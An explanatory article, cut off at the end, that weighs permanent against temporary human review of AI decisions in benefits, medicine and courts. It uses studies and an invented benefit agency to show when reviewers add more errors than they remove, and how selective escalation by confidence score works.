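# Whether human review of AI decisions should be permanent or a temporary way of training the model

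## Human review of AI decisions, and two views of how long it should last

Human review of AI decisions means that people check what an AI system has decided about someone and have the power to change it. Organisations use it for decisions about benefit claims, prescriptions, medical scans, insurance coverage and dismissals. Some people want the review to stop once the AI has proved good enough, while others want it to continue for as long as the AI is in use.

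Nevada hears disputes over unemployment benefits by video call and has a human official review decisions drafted by AI. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an AI system from Google compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then drafts a recommended decision. The official, called an appeals referee, verifies the findings and the law. Gizmodo reported that the draft recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and state officials said it would cut the referee's writing time from several hours to five minutes in some cases. When the agency tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents, according to The Nevada Independent. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, but that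 teaching the system to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

Suppose the referees correct drafts for three years and by the end find hardly anything to correct. Nevada could then let the rulings go out unsigned and move the referees to testing the system and preparing the cases it learns from. That would make the signature a form of temporary review, meaning human checking that an organisation intends to end or shrink once the model has proved good enough. Or Nevada could keep the signature for as long as it uses the system, which is standing review.

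### Where a person can step in

A ruling on unemployment benefit is a consequential decision, one that changes a person's health, money, job, liberty or access to a service. An override is a reviewer's replacement of the model's decision with another. Escalation is the passing of a case from the model to a person, usually because the model is unsure or because a rule sends such cases to staff. An appeal is a human reconsideration that the affected person asks for after the decision. (Nevada's cases are already appeals, against an earlier ruling by the state. The referee's signature is a separate check, on the AI's draft.)

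That signature is an example of prior review, in which a decision takes effect only after a person has approved it. A reviewer who spots an error can stop it before it harms anyone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), regards oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But when every case is reviewed in advance, the work grows with the number of cases.

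Supervision is lighter than approving every decision. The system acts by itself while a person watches, often over many cases at once, and can stop or correct it. Engineers call this person a human "on the loop", as opposed to a human "in the loop", who must approve each action before the system takes it.

Retrospective review starts after decisions have taken effect. Reviewers usually check a selection of decisions. If the selection is random, it is an audit sample, and they can use it to estimate how often the system errs. They cannot prevent the wrong decisions they find, but they can correct them and have the system repaired. An appeal also comes after the decision, but the affected person picks the case.

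A hospital can use several kinds of human review at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist overrides wrong outputs for individual patients. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for drift, meaning a change in the cases, the rules or people's behaviour that makes a model less accurate than when its developers tested it. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The hospital could drop the radiologist's check on each scan and keep the other kinds of review.

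### How a model learns, and how it errs

Developers can train a model to decide benefit claims using past claims that somebody has labelled with the right answer, pay or refuse. During training, they make many small adjustments to the numbers inside the model to bring its answers closer to the labels. They then test it on labelled claims held back from training, because a model can match the label on every claim it has seen and still do badly on new ones. The share it gets wrong in the test is their estimate of its error rate. Nevada's trial on old appeals was a test of this kind.

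Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learn from huge amounts of text that people haven't labelled. People then select, clean and label data for later tuning, as Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), and OpenAI has people score its models' answers. When a reviewer overrides an AI decision, the reviewer's answer could also be used as a label, and the idea that review is a way of teaching the model rests on this.

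Many models also produce a confidence score, which estimates how likely an answer is to be right. If the scores are accurate, about nine in ten of the answers scored at 90% are correct. If they are inaccurate, a model may give high scores to answers that are often wrong. Organisations use the scores to choose which cases to escalate. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that ought to alert an official when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, or when there is hardship that no document records. But it warns against assuming that this will happen, because a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed, particularly if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over.

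When deciding a claim, the model can make a false approval, which pays someone who does not qualify, or a false denial, which refuses someone who does. A single error rate doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, which matters for review because the two kinds come to light in different ways. People who are wrongly refused have every reason to complain, if they know how, but hardly anyone contests a payment they should not have received. With medical scans, a missed disease can go unnoticed for months, while a false alarm usually leads to another test.

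### Temporary or standing

People who think review should be temporary see it as a stage in building the system. Reviewers' corrections show where the model fails, developers train the model on those corrections, and errors become rarer. Eventually the reviewers are mostly approving correct decisions, and their knowledge would be more useful for writing harder tests and labelling difficult cases.

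For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior people in fields from banking to defence, mostly about AI in software engineering. Nearly all treated a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. A consultant on subsea vehicles for energy companies wanted people in the loop at the start and thought that, as confidence grew, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human." An earlier trial had shown the risk of moving too fast. Engineers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests, and the $5 million vehicle strayed off course until its kill switch cut in.

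Others object to the delay that human review causes. In *The Shifting Bottleneck*, the Substack commentator ashbhatia calls the human in the loop "always a temporary narrative" that was useful for calming people while AI spread. Ashbhatia argues that a person in the middle of an automated process is a bottleneck. When AI writes code faster, for example, the code has to wait for senior engineers to read it. Ashbhatia still proposes that people decide what to do and check whether it worked, but considers even the checking a temporary role.

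The strongest argument against permanent human review is that it causes harm. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. A doctor assigned to correct the AI's errors would then make care worse. Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it lose skill. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports some of the essay's evidence, including a comparison on complex real cases. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, compared with 15.9% for twenty internal medicine physicians who worked on 302 of them.

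The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated examinations, and that a few recent studies still found doctors equal to AI or better. Two of its four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. None of this refutes the argument, but it applies only to tasks at which the AI is already reliably better, and an organisation has to establish that for its own task before it can use the conclusion.

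Professional bodies in medicine take the opposite side. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. It opposes AI replacing a physician's review when health insurers decide what to cover, and it calls for regular audits, including after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. One delegate, quoted in the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, feared "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship" if autonomous agents replaced doctors' decisions. The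 AMA represents the physicians who would do the reviewing, so it has an interest too, but more accurate AI diagnoses would not resolve the delegate's worry about that relationship.

Researchers who defend oversight usually argue from safety. Gaube and colleagues treat it as one layer of a system's safety and control infrastructure, which guards against drift, technical breakdown, deliberate attack and unfair treatment. A good test result at launch does not rule out any of these in later years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers to give the needs of overseers the same weight as the capability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They think the present design of agents makes oversight harder and that long use of AI weakens the abilities oversight depends on. The EDPS also wants human judgement built into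 automated decisions, but warns that merely adding a person ensures nothing. Reviewers may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Serious defenders of standing review therefore want reviewers to examine decisions before approving them.

Some organisations have made the commitment a rule. A bank in the study by Bosch and colleagues requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems. In a defence case, national law makes people responsible for lethal decisions regardless of what the technology can do, although the interviewee thought the law would change quickly in an active conflict.

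A position between the two views keeps people for some of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends monitoring AI agents, reviewing their actions in batches, and requiring human decisions at set points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Operators can relax the approval requirements for an agent that has shown it is reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default." In radiology, Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar would divide the work between AI and doctors instead of having AI assist doctors, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In a benefits office, the middle position would let the model decide the clear claims while officials took the escalated ones, audited a sample of the rest and heard appeals.

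### Every decision, the system, and the person affected

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that every decision needs a reviewer, that some people must keep checking the system, and that a person affected by a decision must be able to reach a human. An organisation can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Human involvement is part of making the decision, while human intervention is something a person can request after a significant decision that was wholly automated. The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome and must consider any new evidence the person provides. Spot checks do not count as human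 intervention because the person affected does not initiate them.

Appeals also do not replace spot checks. False approvals almost never lead to complaints, so an office can hear every appeal promptly and still not know how well its system performs. Having a clerk sign each decision does not by itself give a refused claimant anyone to talk to.

The two camps agree on some forms of human oversight. ashbhatia would drop human review of each decision but, for now, keep people to validate results. Emanuel and colleagues rely on the finding that when an AI outperforms people, their corrections make its results worse. This counts against correcting the AI case by case, but it doesn't justify ending audits of a sample of its decisions or leaving patients with nobody to complain to. The AMA wants both audits and physician review of coverage decisions. The camps disagree most about whether a person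 should review each decision.

### An invented benefit agency

An invented example puts numbers on that disagreement. A benefit agency decides claims by model, with these figures:

- The agency decides 100,000 claims a year.
- At launch the model is wrong on 5% of them; two years later it is wrong on 1%.
- A reviewer corrects 60% of the model's errors. This is the catch rate.
- A reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the model's correct decisions. This is the wrong-override rate.
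- At launch, the 10,000 claims on which the model is least confident hold 4,100 of its 5,000 errors.

A decision counts as wrong here if the agency's rules, properly applied to the full facts, would have led to a different one. The invented figures don't separate false approvals from false denials. They also assume that the reviewer's two rates stay the same over the two years. This assumption favors the reviewer, because someone who finds errors every day may well read more carefully than someone who now finds almost none.

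## How many errors reviewers catch, and how many they add

Reviewers remove errors when they correct the model's wrong decisions and add errors when they overturn its right ones. Whether they remove more than they add depends on how often the model errs. A team that reduces errors at launch can therefore increase them two years later if the model has improved, even if the reviewers are as skilled as before.

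Let e be the model's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrong-override rate. Reviewers miss a share 1 − c of the model's errors, so e × (1 − c) of all decisions stay wrong. The model's correct decisions are a share 1 − e of the total, and reviewers overturn a share w of those. Adding the two gives:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

In the invented agency at launch, reviewers correct 3,000 of the model's 5,000 errors and miss 2,000. They also overturn 2% of its 95,000 correct decisions, which adds 1,900 errors. Reviewing every claim therefore cuts wrong decisions from 5,000 to 3,900. Two years later, the model makes 1,000 errors. Reviewers correct 600 and miss 400, but they also overturn 2% of the 99,000 correct decisions, which adds 1,980 errors. The agency ends up with 2,380 wrong decisions, more than twice the 1,000 it would have had without review.

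Review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when it removes as many as it adds, so e × c = (1 − e) × w. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate, w / (c + w). For the agency this is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. If the model's error rate is lower than that, reviewing every claim increases the number of errors.

At low error rates, the share of correct decisions a reviewer overturns (w) matters much more than the share of errors the reviewer catches (c). Even a reviewer who caught all 1,000 errors would leave the agency with 1,980 wrong decisions, all of them correct before the review. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors reduces the number of wrong decisions only by overturning fewer than about six in every thousand correct ones.

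The agency can tell whether review reduces errors without knowing how often reviewers catch errors or how often they add them. When the only possible answers are pay and refuse, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. At launch, 3,000 of 4,900 overrides are right (61%), but two years later only 600 of 2,580 are right (23%). The agency could detect this change by carefully rechecking a random sample of overrides.

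### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrongly refused claimant may lose their home while a wrong payment costs the agency some money. In the second case above, reviewers remove 600 errors and add 1,980. Review would still reduce total harm if the removed errors were, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the added ones. If reviewers overturn approvals as readily as denials, there is no reason to expect such a difference.

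Reviewers could check only the denials. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two years after launch the model denies 20,000 claims and that 800 of its 1,000 errors are false denials. It is wrong on 4% of denials, which is above the break-even rate. Reviewers correct 480 of the false denials and wrongly approve 384 of the 19,200 claims the model rightly denied. Total errors fall from 1,000 to 904. False denials fall from 800 to 320, while false approvals rise from 200 to 584.

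So the agency does a fifth of the reviewing and gets a better result, especially if it regards a wrongful refusal as the worse mistake. The result depends on where the errors are. If only 400 of them were false denials, reviewers would correct 240 and add 392, and the agency would have to decide how many wrong payments it would accept to prevent one wrong refusal. (It could also choose claims for review by the model's confidence.)

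### Measured rates in clinics

Few studies publish enough to calculate both rates. One that does is Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, which brings together seven studies of clinicians. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, then saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. The published counts give these rates:

| Task | AI wrong | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers overturned | Break-even error rate | Final decision wrong |
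|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 23% | 22.7% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11% | 11.8% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 16.5% | 49% | 16% | 25% | 22.1% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 19.2% | 39% | 10% | 20% | 19.7% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 63% | 10% | 14% | 15.8% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27.1% | 42% | 5% | 12% | 19.8% |

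In four of the seven, the clinicians' final decisions were wrong more often than the AI's answers. In all four, the AI had also been more accurate than the clinicians' first diagnoses. In the other three, the clinicians' first diagnoses were slightly more accurate than the AI's answers, and their final decisions were more accurate than either.

These clinicians overturned between 5% and 20% of the AI's correct answers, so the agency's invented 2% is not pessimistic. Even combining the best catch rate in the table with the lowest wrong-override rate gives a break-even point of about 6%. But five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and every AI in the table erred far more often than the agency's model. Clinicians who knew that an AI was right 99% of the time would probably overrule it less often.

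### Do people improve on the AI?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in a much larger body of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The paper compared performance using Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

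The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). In one experiment in the set, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI.

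Those experiments mostly tested older systems that sort cases into categories, and there were signs that the loss was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect. The loss has since reappeared with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

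The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between studies, and the agents' work was checked on only 30 papers at each step. The estimate is therefore a weak guide to what would happen in any particular office, but it does make it hard to assume that human approval improves a good model's decisions.

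In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Yale economist Ali Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks, some alone and others with one of thirteen language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52. The models' unedited answers improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. People using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They therefore improved on the answers of weak models, but with the strongest ones they handed in worse work than the model produced alone.

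Participants in this study wrote their own submissions with a chatbot's help rather than approving or changing a finished answer, so it was not quite a test of review. They rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5 on average, so some of the lost quality may come from people who hardly used it. Medical trials come closer to testing review, and their results are less stark. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI alone.

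### What the reviewer knows that the model does not

Suppose a benefits official sees a payslip that suggests undeclared income, and then sees that the model has refused the claim. The official may treat the refusal as a second piece of evidence, even though the model based it on the same payslip. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it makes assistance harmful. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number from pieces of evidence. The precision of an estimate is higher the less it tends to miss by. Let p be the precision of what anyone could guess beforehand, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared error is then:

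- 1 / (p + h) for the person alone
- 1 / (p + a) for the AI alone
- 1 / T + 2λa / T² for the person with the AI, where T = p + h + a

The last term is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice. Suppose p and h are 1 and the person already has two thirds of the AI's evidence. If the AI is less than two thirds as precise as the person, it makes the person's estimates worse. If it is between two thirds and about 1.1 times as precise, the two together do better than either alone. Above that, the AI does best by itself. If the person already has more than three quarters of the AI's evidence, combining the two is never the best choice.

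Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone will eventually do better than a person using it. That would favour temporary review, but the conclusion depends on λ, the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's. When λ is zero, the penalty disappears and the person with the AI always does better than the AI alone, however precise the AI becomes. In this model, the person also never does harm if they know exactly how much evidence they share with the AI and allow for it.

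The accuracy case for permanent review is therefore strongest where reviewers can get facts the model cannot, for example by phoning a claimant's employer. It is much weaker where an official rereads the file the model has already read. The paper is theoretical and does not measure overlap in practice, but radiologists do seem to make the mistake it describes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

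### Overrides in courts and benefit offices

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but were lenient with young defendants whose scores were high, and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which summarises their study, also describes a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score for deciding whom to release before trial. Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

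Judges who saw that assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts. This figure measures how often the judges agreed with the tool, not who was right when they disagreed. The review also describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. The study found some evidence that these judges were better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm did not have. If so, an average catch rate would hide a useful difference between reviewers, and a court or agency might do better by choosing its reviewers carefully than by having more decisions reviewed.

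*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for US food benefits in which AI flags suspected payment errors and staff correct them. It assumes that staff correct 60% of the real errors the AI flags, a figure each agency would have to measure for itself. Under that assumption, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target by relying on flags alone, and 24 reached it when staff also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI missed.

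### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias makes people follow a machine's wrong advice and stop looking for problems the machine has not flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed an automated recommendation they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. Dermatologists in a 2020 study became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

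A good model encourages reviewers to check less carefully, since careful checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 recruiters, who used 44 job applications to judge whether candidates were good at mathematics. Some had an AI that was right 75% of the time, and others had one that was right 85% of the time. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the worse AI and 74% with the better one, so the more accurate AI did not lead to more accurate decisions.

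Collins doubts that the small gap between the two AI groups would appear again if the experiment were repeated, because the statistical evidence was borderline and the recruiters read slightly different descriptions of the two systems, which may have caused the gap. Collins also argues, contrary to the usual reading of the experiment, that the recruiters with the better AI trusted it too little in one respect, since they would have scored 85% if they had accepted all its recommendations.

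Automation bias lowers both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate. A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors and adds none. Suppose that two years after launch, the invented agency's reviewers trust the model so much that they catch only 30% of errors but overturn only 0.5% of correct decisions. The agency then has 1,195 wrong decisions, compared with 2,380 with the more active reviewers and 1,000 with no review. The complacent reviewers do less damage here than the active ones, but the agency is paying for very little checking, and if the model suddenly got worse, they would miss most of the additional errors.

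Rare errors are harder to spot, even for someone who is trying. An official in the invented agency who reads 50 claims a day has two or three errors to find each day at launch, but only one every other day two years later. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When one image in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. As the proportion of cancerous cells rose, misses fell and false alarms increased. Earlier research found the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening.

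A second or third reviewer may not help, because rarity makes every reviewer more likely to miss an error. If each person spots a cancerous cell 49% of the time, a majority of three spots it only 48.5% of the time. In the experiment, when 10% of the cells were cancerous, taking the majority view of seven students led to more misses. Benefit officials reading files may do better than undergraduates looking at cells, but the agency's errors are ten times rarer than the cancerous cells were.

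Time pressure also makes review harder. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers did not measure how many errors the groups caught. A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built one that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

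Reviewers' behaviour also changes with experience. They may come to trust the model too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to believe it. Rates that an agency measures in the first month of review may therefore be badly out of date by the second year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes in behaviour.

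### Judging before seeing the model's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that two checks protect best when they are independent and fail on different cases, and that a reviewer who sees the model's decision first is more likely to miss the model's errors.

All seven of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed worked this way, yet in four of them the clinicians' final answers were still less accurate than the AI's. On the knee scans, the main problem was that radiologists kept their own wrong answers. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they kept their own 238 times out of 284. Automation bias was a smaller problem, since they gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI only 21 times out of 223. Recording a judgement first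 protects it from the AI's influence, but the same person still has to choose between the two answers.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe a method that removes that choice. A person and an AI decide separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues calculated how this would have worked on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. In all ten, the method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

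Using an independent tie-breaker worked better than giving people the AI's advice when the AI was right and the first person was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of those cases, while people who received its advice changed their minds in 34%. Tie-breakers did worse when the AI was wrong. They rejected its answer 47% of the time, while advised people who disagreed with it kept their own answer 80% of the time. The tie-breaker method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

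To apply the formula to the same rule, suppose officials at the invented agency, working alone, are right on 90% of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Two officials then correct 81% of the model's errors, because both must be right, and overturn 1% of its correct decisions, because both must be wrong. Break-even falls from 3.2% to about 1.2%, and wrong decisions at launch fall to 1,900, from 3,900 under ordinary review.

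Even so, two years later this more careful method produces 1,180 errors where the model alone would make 1,000. It is also expensive, because officials have to decide every claim from scratch and break about 14,000 ties in the first year. The real result would probably be worse, because the same cases tend to be hard for both people and models, as the 47% figure suggests.

### Test cases with known answers

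All these calculations need values for c and w, which are hard to estimate from ordinary work once a model is good. Two years after launch, a thousand of the invented agency's claims contain only about ten errors. The agency can add test claims whose right answer it already knows, show reviewers a wrong model decision on each, and count how many they correct. With 200 such claims and a true catch rate of 60%, the estimate would usually fall within seven percentage points of the true rate. Estimating the wrong-override rate takes a separate test, using claims that the model decided correctly. With a thousand of those and a true rate of 2%, the estimate would usually be within one percentage point. The agency has to stop any of these test decisions from taking effect.

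*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the invented agency's reviewers caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, review would break even at an AI error rate of about 6%. Reviewing every claim would then have added errors from the first day, raising the total from 5,000 to 5,400.

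Tests that use planted errors can mislead if those errors are easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. If reviewers miss 60% of the machine's errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the test has overstated how well they catch real errors. An agency can reduce this risk by planting mistakes the model has actually made. Where software also checks the decisions, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends counting the planted errors that get past every layer of checking, because human reviewers may never see a case that an automated monitor failed to flag.

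The mix of test cases can also change which errors reviewers make. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment with 290 people on a platform where the public labels medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned immediately whether they had labeled those correctly. One in five of the remaining images showed a cancerous cell. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of one in five, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms.

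Adding wrong test claims could do more harm than good at an agency with a good model. Two years after launch, the invented agency would have to add about 10,000 of them to the year's work for errors to appear in one claim out of ten. If this raised the catch rate from 60% to 75% but also raised the wrong-override rate from 2% to 3%, errors on real claims would rise from 2,380 to 3,220. A smaller number of test claims would still measure the catch rate without teaching reviewers to expect a mistake in every batch.

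## Letting the model decide some cases and people the rest

A model usually makes more errors on some kinds of case than on others. If it gives low confidence scores to the cases it tends to get wrong, an agency can use selective automation, sending those cases to people and letting the model decide the rest. The model makes a decision on each claim and gives it a confidence score, which software compares with a threshold set by the agency. If the score reaches the threshold, the decision takes effect. Otherwise, the claim goes to an official.

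At launch, the 10,000 claims on which the invented agency's model is least confident contain 4,100 of its 5,000 errors. Suppose officials review only those claims. They miss 40% of the 4,100 errors, which leaves 1,640, and overturn 2% of the 5,900 correct decisions, which adds 118 new errors. The 90,000 claims that nobody reviews contain another 900. The agency ends up with 2,658 wrong decisions, compared with 3,900 if it reviews every claim and 5,000 if it reviews none.

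Review works well on the 10,000 claims because the model is wrong on 41% of them, far above the break-even rate of 3.2%, at which officials add as many errors as they correct. The model is wrong on only 1% of the other claims. Officials who also reviewed those would correct 540 errors but add 1,782 new ones.

Selective review can therefore stay useful after reviewing everything has become harmful. Suppose that two years after launch, 82% of the invented model's 1,000 errors are still in the 10,000 claims with the lowest confidence scores. Reviewing only those claims would leave 692 wrong decisions, compared with 1,000 without review and 2,380 with full review. But this benefit depends on the errors staying concentrated there. If those claims contained fewer than about 320 errors, reviewing them would add more errors than it corrected.

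### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let q be the probability that the model's decision on a claim is wrong, c the catch rate and w the wrong-override rate. A review prevents q × c errors on average and adds (1 − q) × w. If an error costs L and a review costs k, the review is worth its cost when:

q > (w + k/L) / (c + w)

If reviews are free, the invented agency should escalate claims that have more than a 3.2% chance of being wrong, which is the break-even rate. If an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $20, it should escalate claims that have more than a 6.5% chance of being wrong, or confidence below 93.5%. If a review costs $100, the confidence threshold falls to about 81%.

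The agency may also want different thresholds for approvals and denials. Suppose it decides that wrongly refusing someone costs $3,000, wrongly paying someone costs $1,000, and a review costs $20. It should then send denials for review when confidence is below about 98%, but approvals only when it is below about 88%. Reviewing an approval is less useful because it can prevent only a wrong payment, the less expensive error, and may cause a wrong refusal.

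These calculations need accurate confidence scores, which researchers call calibrated. If a model's scores are inaccurate, the agency can correct them using past claims whose right answers it knows. It groups those claims by score and measures how often the model was right in each group. If the model was right on only 85% of the claims it scored at 95%, the agency treats a score of 95% as 85%. The agency has to repeat the correction when the kinds of claims it receives change.

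An agency that reviews the 10,000 lowest-scoring claims needs wrong decisions to score lower than right ones, but it does not need calibrated scores. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents' confidence scores separate wrong answers from right ones. The researchers, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, gave 16 agents 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence.

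One way to judge such scores is to pick a right verdict and a wrong one at random and see which has the higher score. If the scores were useless, the right verdict would score higher half the time. For the 16 agents, it scored higher between 56% and 71% of the time, counting ties as half, and the more accurate agents were no better at this than the others. The invented agency's figures imply at least 88%, so the example makes selective automation look better than it would with scores like these agents'. If the agency's 10,000 least confident claims held only 2,000 of the 5,000 errors, reviewing them would leave 3,960 wrong decisions, slightly more than reviewing everything.

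Poor ranking makes a system more expensive to run because people have to review more cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate in the study, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues chose a threshold for each agent using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To reach a target of 76% correct, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6% because its confidence was a better guide to its errors.

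### When reviewers find the same cases hard

The invented agency's result depends on officials doing as well on the hardest claims as on the rest. They may not, because missing documents or unclear rules make a claim hard for anyone. Suppose that on the 10,000 escalated claims, officials catch only 40% of errors and overturn 5% of correct decisions. The agency then has 3,655 wrong decisions, which is still much better than 5,000, but it loses more than two fifths of the benefit.

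Reviewing these claims would do harm only if officials did it very badly. Because there are so many errors among the claims, review adds more errors than it removes only if the wrong-override rate is above about 70% of the catch rate. Officials who decided by coin toss would exceed that threshold, removing 2,050 errors and adding 2,950.

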